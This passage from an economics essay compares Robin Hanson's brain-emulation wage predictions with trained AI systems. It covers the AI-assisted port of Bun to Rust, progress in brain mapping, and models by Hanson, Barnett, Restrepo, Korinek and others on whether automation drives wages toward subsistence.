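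Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and other work where a person is waiting, and standard speed for long tasks that the model does alone. Hanson expected emulations that work with people to run at about human speed, but Anthropic's customers pay extra to speed up that kind of work, presumably because the person's time costs more than the model's. Hanson was closer in thinking that temporarily moving a mind to faster hardware might carry a substantial switching cost. A customer who turns on fast mode mid-conversation has to pay the full fast price for everything the model has already read.

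### A program ported in eleven days

A software project from May 2026 makes it possible to roughly separate the contribution of workers' speed from that of their number. Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026) describes how instances of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did this in 11 days under his supervision. He used about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one instance wrote code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 instances each, or about 64 instances in total.

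Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, though he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. If he is right, work that would have taken one engineer three years took 11 days, which is roughly a hundred times faster.

The instances wrote 690 million tokens, or about 726 a second. Sumner doesn't give the speed of a single instance. At Opus 5's 52.8 tokens a second, that output would take about 14 instances writing nonstop, or one instance writing for 151 days, which is about 3,600 hours. Three engineers who each work 1,800 hours a year would put in 5,400. On these figures, the hundredfold gain is a factor of about 14 from running instances in parallel, multiplied by nearly 5 from working through nights and weekends and only 1.5 from working faster. If all 64 instances were busy throughout, each worked at about a third of an engineer's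 pace, and the number of instances accounts for even more of the gain.

Porting code suits this way of working. Sumner could hand out the 1,448 files separately because he and the model had first written a guide to translating each pattern, and Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks. The guide provided much of the coordination that Hanson wanted from a single fast mind.

Even so, the main stages had to follow one another. Writing the code took about two days and clearing the compiler's errors about 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Much of the remaining time went into getting the program to start and then to pass its tests on six combinations of operating system and processor. Those tests can't run until the program starts, and some take more than a minute however fast the tester thinks. One slow search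 froze the disk for minutes, and the machine crashed several times when it ran out of disk space. Early on, instances that shared a folder interfered with one another's work until Sumner banned the commands responsible. More instances would not have shortened these delays and would probably have made some worse.

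## Whether the copy can do the whole job

Jarred Sumner decided that Bun was worth moving to Rust, and he supervised the instances that moved it. Deciding and supervising are also part of an engineer's job, and Hanson's prediction about wages depends on software taking over those tasks too.

An accurate emulation would meet this requirement for mental work in any job. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates why with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of her would recall the memory or report that it was missing, because it reproduces the brain processes that produced the diary. Similarly, an emulated lawyer could calm a nervous client or learn a new filing system even if nobody had tested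 her on either. The developer of a trained system can't assume this, because training develops some abilities and not others, and someone has to find out which.

Physical work requires more than a brain. In his 1998 paper, Hanson expected an emulation to manage it too, given a well-engineered android body.

### Tasks as land and machines as water

In his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson pictured the economy's tasks as a landscape partly covered by sea. The higher the land, the greater people's advantage over machines at that task. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground. Machines do the tasks that are under water, and people and machines do equally well along the shore. When machines become cheaper or better, the water rises and covers more tasks.

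When machines take over some tasks, the tasks left to people become more valuable. Hanson's example is the mass-produced car of the 1920s. It lowered the earnings of saddle makers and stable hands but raised those of machinists and car designers, since a good design was worth far more once a factory could build it in large numbers. Hanson thought the gains had outweighed the losses so far because each advance had let machines take over only a small share of tasks.

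Emulations would need the same hardware for nearly every job, which Hanson compares to a wide plateau. An emulated cook plans a menu about as well as the original cook, and an emulated lawyer drafts about as well as the original lawyer. While the hardware costs much more than people do, emulations take almost no jobs. Once the costs are close, a small further fall in price makes emulations cheaper in a vast number of occupations at about the same time.

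Because people's pay differs, however, emulations would spread from well-paid work to badly paid work over several years. Suppose an emulation costs $120 an hour to run and the cost halves every two years. It could compete immediately with a lawyer who costs her firm $120 an hour, but it would take six years to compete with a clerk who costs $15. That is still fast compared with the two centuries over which machines have been taking over human tasks.

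### A model with a continuum of jobs

Hanson's 1998 paper contains a mathematical version of the same idea. Hanson numbers the economy's jobs from 0 to 1 in order of people's advantage over computers. Total output *Y* is given by

ln *Y* = ln *A* + *β* ln *K* + *ρ* ∫₀¹ ln *f*(*θ*) d*θ*.

Here *A* is the general level of technology, *K* is capital other than computers, and *f*(*θ*) is the amount of work that goes into job *θ*. The constants *β* and *ρ* set the importance of capital and of work. The logarithm makes all the jobs complements, so more work in one job raises the value of work in every other. People and computers can both supply the work:

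*f*(*θ*) = *a*(*θ*) *h*(*θ*) + *m*(*θ*).

Job *θ* employs *h*(*θ*) people and *m*(*θ*) units of computer labour, and one person can replace *a*(*θ*) of those units. Since *a* rises with *θ*, computers do every job below a single border job, *b*, and people do every job above it. As computers get cheaper, *b* rises.

The human wage *w* then satisfies two equations:

*w* = *ρ*(1 − *b*)*Y*/*H* and *w* = *a*(*b*) *v*,

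where *H* is the number of human workers and *v* is what a unit of computer labour earns. The equation on the left holds because each job receives an equal slice of total income in this model. People earn the slices for the jobs they still do and share them among themselves. The one on the right holds because one person and *a*(*b*) units of computer labour do the same amount of work in the border job, so they must earn the same. If interest rates stay constant, *v* falls as fast as computer prices.

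In a numerical example from Hanson, people's advantage over machines is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year. Machines then go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three-quarters in four years.

He doesn't work out the wage, but either equation gives it. Over the four years, *a*(*b*) triples and *v* falls to a quarter of its starting value, so the wage falls by a quarter. The other equation gives the same result, because output per person grows to about 2.25 times its starting level while the share of jobs that people do falls to a third. The amount of computer labour per human worker grows 27-fold.

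No one becomes unemployed in this model. Wages fall because the same number of people crowd into a third as many kinds of job. The model lets them switch jobs freely and assumes everyone is equally good at the jobs that remain, so a displaced bookkeeper can immediately become a surgeon. In practice, some people would probably lose much more than a quarter of their pay and others would gain.

The equations also show how wages can rise through a long period of automation and then fall. To keep wages level, output per person has to grow by only a third while machines take the first 25 per cent of jobs. It then has to triple as their share rises to 75 per cent, and grow another fivefold as their share rises to 95 per cent.

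The difference in human advantage between the two jobs matters a great deal. In the table, only that difference changes, and Hanson's assumptions about computer prices and growth stay the same.

| Human advantage at the 75th-percentile job, compared with the 25th | Years for machines to go from 25% to 75% of jobs | Human wage at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | 2 | 0.5 times |
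| 3 times as large (Hanson's example) | 4 | 0.75 times |
| 10 times as large | 6 | 1.15 times |
| 30 times as large | 8 | 1.7 times |

The top row is close to Hanson's plateau, where wages halve in two years. On steep land, machines take over just as many jobs in the end, but people's wages rise. So it doesn't follow from the model that automating most jobs must lower wages, unless we add an assumption about the land. Wages also depend on growth. If output per person grew by 2 per cent a year instead of 22, Hanson's threefold case would take six years and wages would fall by more than 60 per cent. In his full model, growth depends partly on how many jobs machines do, so the two can't vary independently as they do here.

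Beyond the 75th percentile, the outcome depends on the jobs where people have the greatest advantage over machines. If that advantage has an upper limit, Hanson finds that wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. If it keeps rising steeply enough towards the last few jobs, wages can go on growing. The mathematics doesn't show which of these is true.

In the numerical example, computers get cheaper while people's advantage at each job stays the same. Hanson notes later in the paper that better software would instead lower that advantage over time, which describes machine learning better. A new training method can make a system much better at programming and no better at managing a building site, so people's advantage shrinks in some jobs and not in others. This can change the order in which computers take over jobs, and a job where people once had a large advantage can be automated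 before jobs where their advantage was smaller.

### Why Hanson expected emulations first

The plateau is thus a feature of emulations, and trained systems may never go through one. So the likelihood of the sudden wage collapse Hanson describes depends partly on which kind of software arrives first.

In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson guessed that copying the brain offered the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century. He expected computers and scanners to be fast and cheap enough in a few decades. Models of every type of neuron part might take longer, but researchers already had good enough models of some types after modest effort, and he saw no reason to expect the others to be harder. However, researchers tend to begin with the easy types, which is a reason to expect the others to be harder.

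He thought other routes were unlikely to succeed soon. One was Cyc, a project whose staff had spent 23 years entering common-sense facts into a database, mostly by hand. Its supporters hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to read everything people had written and learn from it at an increasing pace. Software later learned from an enormous amount of human writing by training directly on the text, without a database of hand-entered facts.

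Hanson's main evidence that other kinds of AI were far away was an informal survey. In 2012 he attended a conference on probability in AI, a field he had worked in two decades earlier. *AI Progress Estimate* reports that the most impressive demonstration there was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges found 27 per cent of its sentences true and 8 per cent both relevant and worth mentioning. Hanson and a few others with twenty years in the field estimated that it had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human-level ability in that time, without noticeable acceleration.

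At that rate, the whole distance takes between 200 years (20 ÷ 0.10) and 400 years (20 ÷ 0.05). Hanson kept asking experts until 2017. He always asked about their subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't pick only the areas that had done well. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5 per cent for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan estimated 10 per cent for representing knowledge. Claire Cardie estimated 20 per cent for natural language, which implies a century in all. Aaron Dollar estimated less than 1 per cent for robotic grasping, which implies more than two thousand years. Boi Faltings said that programs that solve constraint problems, such as timetabling, had passed human level before the twenty years began.

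These experts knew their subjects well, but nobody can measure what fraction of the distance to human ability a field has covered, and the calculation assumes that progress continues at the same rate for centuries. It also ignores the reports of three consecutive respondents in 2015 and 2016, from data analysis, language and robotics, who told Hanson that progress had recently sped up.

The result also depends heavily on who is asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applies Hanson's method to a larger survey of AI researchers from 2016. The estimate is 36 years using all the answers, but 142 years using only those from people who had spent at least twenty years in their subfield, the kind of expert Hanson preferred. Of all respondents, 67 per cent thought progress was accelerating.

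Hanson had not changed his mind by September 2019, when AI Impacts interviewed him for *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. He said that earlier booms had also produced demonstrations that amazed people, and that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players, was no more unusual than the surprises of the previous seventy years. He thought a sudden advance across many abilities was unlikely because he believed that intelligence consists of many tools, each useful for a limited range of problems, and that innovation mostly arrives in small pieces. He said examples of large single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view, and he suggested tracking the automation of American jobs to measure progress.

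Training large models on text comes close to such an example. Within a few years, one general method improved translation, question answering, programming and the description of pictures. Hanson's survey had treated areas like these as separate fields, each with its own amount of progress left to make. His objection to judging by demonstrations was reasonable in 2019, but it is weaker now that companies pay for the work these systems do.

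Some readers thought the order hardly mattered, because emulations would bring about other human-level AI within hours. Hanson answered by counting doublings of the economy instead of years. At one doubling every fifteen years, the economy would double twenty times in three centuries. If emulations arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and an economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience more than 800 years in that time, long enough to make the period worth studying. But if other human-level AI were only thirty years away when the count began, only one doubling would remain after emulations arrived halfway. Much of the importance of an emulation era therefore depends on the same doubtful survey.

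### How far brain emulation has come

Building an emulation requires recordings of what neurons do in a living brain, a map of how they connect, and a computer model based on both. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300. Most recordings of this kind take between 1 and 30 readings a second, too few to catch every signal a neuron sends.

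Maps have advanced further, partly because a dead brain doesn't move and researchers can take as long as they need. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest complete map to date, of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many, and Januszewski and Jain say that modelling one "remains out of reach". The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre and contains some 16,000 neurons. People had fully checked 104 of them by the time of the 2025 report.

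Cost is a large part of the difficulty. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that the first map of a worm's nervous system cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron. Machine learning is helping to reduce it. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, put the cost of checking a map of a mouse's brain by hand at $7 billion to $21 billion. Google's PATHFINDER, a trained system that traces neurons through images, has since cut the amount of human checking about eightyfold, an example of machines taking over human work as Hanson describes. With PATHFINDER and better methods of enlarging and labelling tissue, Schons thinks $100 million might now pay for the whole mouse map.

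A map still leaves out much of what an emulation needs. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) describes how a Berkeley group built a working model from the map of a female fly's brain in 2024. The map showed which neurons connect and at how many points. A machine-learning system inferred from the brain images which chemical each connection uses. The researchers couldn't measure each neuron's threshold and timing, so they gave every neuron the same values. When they switched on the model's sugar-tasting neurons, activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They then tested the model's predictions on live flies, and some were right and others wrong.

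In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The video shows the fly walking to food, stopping to clean itself and eating. A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. The company used only a handful of the more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into leg movements. The model receives visual signals, but they hardly affect what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the publicity by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

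The missing features matter for Hanson's argument because an emulated worker that couldn't learn would have the same weakness as today's trained systems, and one without moods or hunger might not behave much like the original. It is also unclear how much of the body an emulation needs. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of a fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026. The map shows that local circuits throughout the nervous system coordinate behaviour together, which challenges the idea that the brain controls it centrally.

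Researchers have run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but with mostly invented wiring. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of natural speed. The team estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells.

The hardware for an accurate emulation may also cost more than Hanson assumed. Schons estimates that a fairly simple model of a neuron needs one million to ten million operations a second, or about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. Elsewhere in the essay he puts the total at about 10¹⁹. Hanson used 10¹⁵ in 1994, so these figures are 100 to 10,000 times higher. If each emulation needs 10¹⁹ operations a second, the chips on which OpenAI could run millions of digital workers would run about a dozen emulations at human speed.

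Schons thinks an accurate model of a fly or larval fish brain could arrive in three to eight years. He suggests the late 2040s for a human brain, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says he could easily be wrong by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also reports that human brain emulation is probably a few decades away. AI might speed up the work, but Schons doubts it would speed up every stage, because much of the time goes into preparing and scanning tissue.

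He also expects the first human emulations to be generic, since researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. That would remove the advantage Hanson's argument starts from. A generic brain would have the full range of human abilities by construction, including the capacity to learn law, but it would have no legal training or memories of practising. Someone would have to educate it before an employer could copy it as a lawyer. At 1,000 times human speed, the 25 years it takes to produce a human lawyer would pass in about nine days, so the delay could be short if the emulation learned as people do and its teachers could keep up.

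Hanson's prediction that human brain emulation will arrive before trained systems that can do every job looks unlikely to hold. Trained systems already do paid work in many fields, while nobody has a complete emulation of a fly. He could still be right, since neither technology exists yet.

### What trained systems leave for people to do

The third link in Hanson's argument therefore has to hold for trained systems despite their uneven abilities. His survey already contained good evidence of this unevenness, since after the same twenty years programs were far better than people at timetabling but could hardly pick up a cup. A task that people find hard may be easy for a machine, and the reverse, so success at one part of a job is weak evidence of success at the others.

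Reliability limits them even at tasks they can do. METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR also gives the length that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, which is shorter. A simple model shows why the difference can be large. If a system is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

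2^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the length it completes half the time. Suppose *T* is ten hours. The system then completes 80 per cent of tasks that take 3.2 hours, but reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about nine minutes.

A success rate of one half can be good enough when someone can check the result quickly and try again. A programmer can run a test in a minute, but a lawyer checking a long contract for a missing clause may need nearly as much time as she would take to write the contract. In both cases a person still has to check the work, so the software complements her. Anthropic's own research fits this pattern, since a person still supervises the work that Claude leads.

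Studies of output find the same kind of limit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* The difference could arise because a release also requires someone to decide what to build, review the changes, test them and deal with users.

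Suppose that writing code takes a share *x* of the work on a release, becomes 2.8 times as fast, and leaves everything else unchanged. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − *x* + *x*/2.8).

This equals 1.3 when *x* is about 36 per cent. Developers may also use the tools to write more code for each release, so the true share could be different. But if 36 per cent is right and the other stages took as long as before, instant coding would raise the number of releases by only about 56 per cent. People who are good at those other stages would become more valuable, like the car designers of the 1920s, as long as software couldn't do their work too.

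## Why wages were predicted to fall to subsistence

The car designers of the 1920s gained from mass production because no machine could design a car. An emulated contract lawyer lacks that protection because a copy of her can do everything she does. In his 1994 essay, Hanson worked out what would happen to her pay, starting with her decision whether to let someone copy her.

Suppose someone offers to pay for the copy. For simplicity, Hanson assumes that the lawyer doesn't care whether she has a double. She keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy starts without them. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. For that, its wages, plus interest on any money it receives at the start, must cover some minimum standard of living. If contract lawyers earn well above that, the copy can even start in debt for its own hardware.

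A made-up example shows how copying can set the pay of a whole trade. Suppose 100,000 contract lawyers each earn $120,000 a year, and an emulated lawyer's hardware, power and space cost $15,000 a year, including loan repayments. Ann, an emulated lawyer, would be content with $5,000 a year beyond that, so she accepts a new copy whenever she expects it to earn at least $20,000. Beth, an equally good emulated lawyer, wants $45,000 beyond her running costs, so she accepts copies only while pay is above $60,000. Both multiply at first, which pushes pay down. Beth stops when pay reaches $60,000, but Ann continues until it reaches $20,000. If clients' total spending on contracts stays the same, the trade then has 600,000 lawyers, and at least two-thirds of them are copies of Ann.

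Hanson's argument holds even if most lawyers are like Beth. It requires only enough lawyers like Ann that they can't agree to limit copies and keep pay up. Human lawyers who won't work for $20,000 have to leave the profession, even though it has grown sixfold. Working faster doesn't help an emulation either, because Hanson measures pay per piece of work and hardware costs rise with speed.

He expected wages to fall later in some trades than in others. Where no emulation knew the work, copies would borrow money to learn it, provided that the pay covered both their minimum and the cost of learning. Programmers would face competition before janitors, since early emulations might lack good bodies. Cheap labour would also reverse the familiar trend toward raising each worker's productivity, because an employer who could add a lawyer for $20,000 would have less reason to buy software that helps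 each lawyer do more.

Pay would stop falling at the lowest wage Ann would accept if no other capable emulation would work for less. Otherwise it would fall until a copy living on any less would work too badly to earn even its reduced living costs. Hanson expected pay to end up near that lower limit, because the emulations willing to accept the least would be copied the most.

### The investors' condition

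In his 1998 paper, Hanson reached a similar result without asking what any worker would accept. His simplest model describes the economy's output as

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵅ *K*ᵝ *M*ᵞ, with *L* = *H* + *U*.

*A* is the general level of technology and *L* is labour, which consists of human workers *H* and machine workers *U*. *M* is ordinary computers, which complement workers, and *K* is all other capital, including education. An input's exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by one per cent. Hanson uses exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. These add up to less than one, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent.

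Because the model adds *H* and *U* together, machine workers are substitutes for people. One more of either raises output by the same amount, the marginal product *αY*/*L*. While machine workers cost too much to build, *U* is zero and the wage is *αY*/*H*, so pay rises in step with output per person, as it has so far.

To see what happens once machine workers are cheap enough, imagine an investor who buys one at price *P*, rents it out for a short time and sells it again. She forgoes the interest her money would have earned, which is *IP* a year at interest rate *I*. She also loses whatever the machine drops in value, which is −*P*′ a year if *P*′ is the rate at which its price changes. If the rent came to more than these two losses, investors would buy more machines, and the extra workers would push the rent down. If it came to less, they would stop buying. The machine's wage *w* therefore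 settles at

*w* = *IP* − *P*′ = (*I* − ln′*P*) *P*,

where ln′*P* is the growth rate of the price, *P*′/*P*. It is negative when computers get cheaper, so subtracting it raises the wage.

If the interest rate is 5 per cent and a machine worker costs $100,000, with its price halving every two years, the price falls at a continuous rate of 34.7 per cent a year. The machine's wage is then (0.05 + 0.347) × $100,000, or about $39,700 a year. Of that, $5,000 is interest and the rest covers the machine's loss of value. Ten years later, the machine costs $3,125 and its wage is about $1,240.

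The formula does not include demand for labour. If employers want more workers, investors build more machines, and the wage stays the same. Higher interest rates raise the wage, and a fast-growing economy might well have them. But at a rate of 50 per cent instead of 5, the wage would fall to any given level only a little over two years later. Interest rates would have to keep rising very quickly to stop the fall.

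Hanson's formula leaves out electricity and wear. A machine that draws one kilowatt around the clock, at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, uses about $880 of electricity a year. If we include electricity, the wage falls towards $880 a year instead of zero. This is a subsistence wage for the machine, but too little for a person to live on in a rich country.

### Falling wages and rising incomes

People earn the same as machine workers in this model because the two are interchangeable. Suppose people earn $60,000 while computer prices are falling as in the illustration. Investors start building machine workers when the price of one falls to about $151,000, and the human wage then halves every two years. Ten years later it is under $1,900. Hanson concludes that wages might well fall below what a person needs to survive.

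Hanson predicts that pay per machine worker will fall, and that human wages will fall with it. Human income can still rise, because it also includes rent, dividends and interest. Suppose someone earns $60,000 from her job and $15,000 from shares, and ten years later the job pays less than $1,900. If the economy has grown tenfold and her shares have kept pace, they bring in $150,000, and her total income has doubled. A neighbour with the same job who owns nothing has less than $1,900 to live on.

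Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, also separate wages from income. They expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people vastly better off. They published the piece on the blog of their own company, Mechanize, which aims to automate work.

Wages in these models are measured in goods, so they already account for falling prices, such as cheaper contracts when lawyers become cheap. When the wage falls, an hour's work buys less on average. Housing and food could make matters worse for people on low wages, because both require land, which cheap workers can't make more of.

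### Services that people want from people

Hanson allowed one exception, for services that people may want only from another person, perhaps because being served by a real human carries status. If customers spend a constant share of all income on such services, the human wage equals that share of output divided by the number of human workers, and it rises as the economy grows. In his example, the share of output that goes to human labour drops from 25 to 5 per cent. Human wages would at first fall to a fifth of what they were, but they would recover once output per person had grown fivefold.

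Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples of "nostalgic jobs", but they also explain why such jobs might not last. If software became a demonstrably fairer judge, people might find it hard to defend leaving trials to humans. A robot priest might also imitate a human one so well, with deliberate imperfections, that nobody could tell the difference.

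Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, add childcare, sport and the supervision of AI. They note that total spending on horses and sailboats has risen and fallen since engines replaced them, but has not approached zero. This is somewhat reassuring, because horses are the standard example of workers that machines made redundant. However, wages depend on how many people share the spending, and everyone who loses a job elsewhere could look for work in fields such as childcare.

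Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that the human touch is beyond machines. He imagines a software therapist who is always available, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks who would insist on a human one. In his model, enough computing can make up for whatever the machine lacks, so even the work people still do pays less than it would cost to automate. Hanson's exception applies only where customers want the person and not just the result. Parents of a sick child probably want the best diagnosis, whoever makes it, while people who go to hear a particular violinist want her, however much computing is available. The exception is real, but it seems to cover far fewer jobs than people now do face to face.

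### Workers with no minimum

A trained system has no minimum income, so the reasoning about Ann and Beth doesn't apply to it. Its owner decides how many instances to run, and each has to earn only its running cost. The prediction is stronger for trained systems in one respect, because their instances cannot keep pay up by all refusing to work for very little, as emulations conceivably might.

The investors' condition carries over unchanged, and Hanson notes that it holds whether the machines repay their own debts or someone owns them outright. He was also thinking of trained or programmed workers from the start. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, he suggests that the computers of the day might already have been powerful enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer, if anyone had known how to write one.

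The cost of running an emulation caps what a person can earn for the same work. If an emulation drafts a contract for $3, no client will pay a human more than $3 for the same contract, and a lawyer who drafts two an hour can earn at most $6 an hour from drafting. The cap applies only to tasks that emulations take over completely, so it doesn't hold down the pay of a lawyer who still has to check every contract.

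Clients also compare her fee with the price of the software, which may be far above its cost. A company with the only system that can draft contracts could charge just under the human rate and keep the difference. Human pay would then fall slightly at first, and drop towards $3 only when a rival offered an equally good system.

### Comparative advantage and scarce computing

Many economists reply that people will always have something to sell, even to machines that do everything better. Their argument relies on *comparative advantage*, which means giving up less of one thing to produce another. Suppose an hour of computing can draft 100 contracts or answer 100 client letters, while a lawyer can draft one contract or answer 20 letters in an hour. To answer 20 letters, the computer gives up 20 contracts and the lawyer gives up only one, so it makes sense to leave the letters to her.

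Her pay depends on the price of computing, because her 20 letters save a fifth of an hour of it. If computing rents for $5 an hour, her work is worth $1 an hour. If computing is so scarce that it rents for $500, she can earn $100. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett 2025) points out that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but puts no lower limit on wages. Barnett defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace people in all work. Before AGI, wages that fell below subsistence rose again, because workers starved and the survivors became scarcer. With AGI, Barnett argues, the lower limit depends on the energy that a machine worker needs.

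The argument that human wages will hold up therefore has to depend on computing being scarce, and Restrepo builds his model around that scarcity. He finds that, in the long run, people earn the value of the computing needed to replace them. He estimates that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and one brain between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, computing capacity would have to double 13 to 23 times to match that of eight billion brains. The figure for computers dates from 2023, so some of those doublings have already happened. Software may also need much more or much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

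Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, even though labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. The proof is a thought experiment in which one per cent of all workers move to a zone without AI, where they produce exactly what they did before AGI. If the economy was already producing as much as it could, the move can't increase total output. These workers must therefore have been adding at least as much outside the zone, and in a competitive market they earn what they add. The result is about total wages, so some groups can lose badly while others gain.

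The proof also assumes, as Restrepo acknowledges, that human skill and computing are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land, it has to outbid data centres for it. Restrepo expects AGI to help relieve such shortages, which would reduce the problem, but the proof would still not hold.

### When factories or land run short

Restrepo and Barnett thus disagree mainly about whether machine workers will run into shortages of something else. Barnett uses a production function similar to Hanson's, with land *W* as a separate input:

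*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

*L* again includes machine workers, and the wage is the marginal product of labour, *aY*/*L*. Barnett does not estimate the exponents. The table uses 0.6 for labour, 0.35 for capital and 0.05 for land, and keeps technology fixed. The land exponent is close to the resource share that Trammell and Korinek report.

| Number of workers | Factories, roads and other capital | Wage compared with before |
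|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | Unchanged | 0.40 |
| 100 times as many | Unchanged | 0.16 |
| 100 times as many | 100 times as much | 0.79 |
| 1 million times as many | 1 million times as much | 0.50 |

A shortage of factories and roads does far more damage to wages than a shortage of land. Such a shortage could well happen because, by Barnett's account, the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling America's railways would take an enormous effort and many permits. But machine workers could also build railways and make discoveries, and Barnett thinks it plausible that wages will hold up or even rise for many years.

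Barnett's long-run pessimism depends on limits to technology. Productivity growth of one per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At some point progress has to slow, and then scarce land and energy push wages down. This reasoning is sound, but it gives little indication of when wages would fall. With the exponents in the table, workers and capital would have to grow by a factor of about 10²⁶ before land alone cut wages to a twentieth of their starting level. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages below human subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within a century. For wages to fall that soon, either the supply of factories must lag far behind the number of workers, or land must be much harder to do without than this formula allows.

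Factories might also lag because investors prefer to build something else. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, investors can pay for equipment that makes people more productive or for robots that work without people. As robots improve, equipment has to earn as much as robots do, so investors provide less of it for each worker. If equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, doubling the robots' efficiency lowers human wages by 29 per cent. To prevent this, technology that helps people work has to improve at least half as fast as the robots.

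Rising wages can themselves lead to automation. Building on Hanson's model, Trammell and Korinek show that even a robot whose price never falls becomes worth buying once wages are high enough. This doesn't require fast progress in AI, although fast progress would make it happen sooner.

Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and investment. They divide work into small tasks that complement one another, and let software take over the simpler ones first. Labour stays scarce as long as

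*K*/*L* > *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*),

where *Φ* is the fraction of tasks that machines can do and one unit of capital *K* does as much as one worker. In other words, there must be more machines for each automated task than people for each remaining one. With ten units of capital per worker, people keep their advantage until machines can do 91 per cent of tasks. But wages peak earlier, at around 83 per cent, and lose about 85 per cent of their value between those two points. Nearly all the damage happens while people still have tasks that no machine can do.

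Their simulations turn this into dates:

- If machines take over one per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow by about 2 per cent a year.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are over.
- If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If machines quickly take over many tasks but others stay out of reach, wages collapse and start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

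These results illustrate the model and are not forecasts. In Hanson's formula, wages keep falling as long as computers get cheaper. But Korinek and Suh hold the cost of a machine constant in terms of goods, so in their model wages drop to what a machine earns and stay there.

Scarce computing only delays the fall in wages in this account. When software suddenly learns a new task, there are at first too few chips to do all of it, and a chip earns as much as the worker it replaces. Wages fall as manufacturers make more chips. Once chips do the whole task, further investment raises wages again, as long as people still have other tasks to do. A fixed resource such as land can make the outcome for wages worse than the table suggests, because it reduces the return on new capital and so discourages investment. When Korinek and Suh assume that a fixed resource receives a tenth of income, wages peak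 after about ten years even with slow, steady automation.

Other forces could keep wages from falling to subsistence. If AI also speeds up research, Korinek and Suh find that wages can recover from a collapse and then grow faster and faster. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have exactly the same skills as locals, and investment keeps up, local wages return to their previous level. If their skills differ even slightly, locals gain overall, because the two groups complement each other. If nothing else is scarce, a small lasting difference between people and machines is enough for wages to rise quickly. If machines can replace people perfectly and natural resources are limited, wages tend towards zero unless technology that helps people keeps improving.

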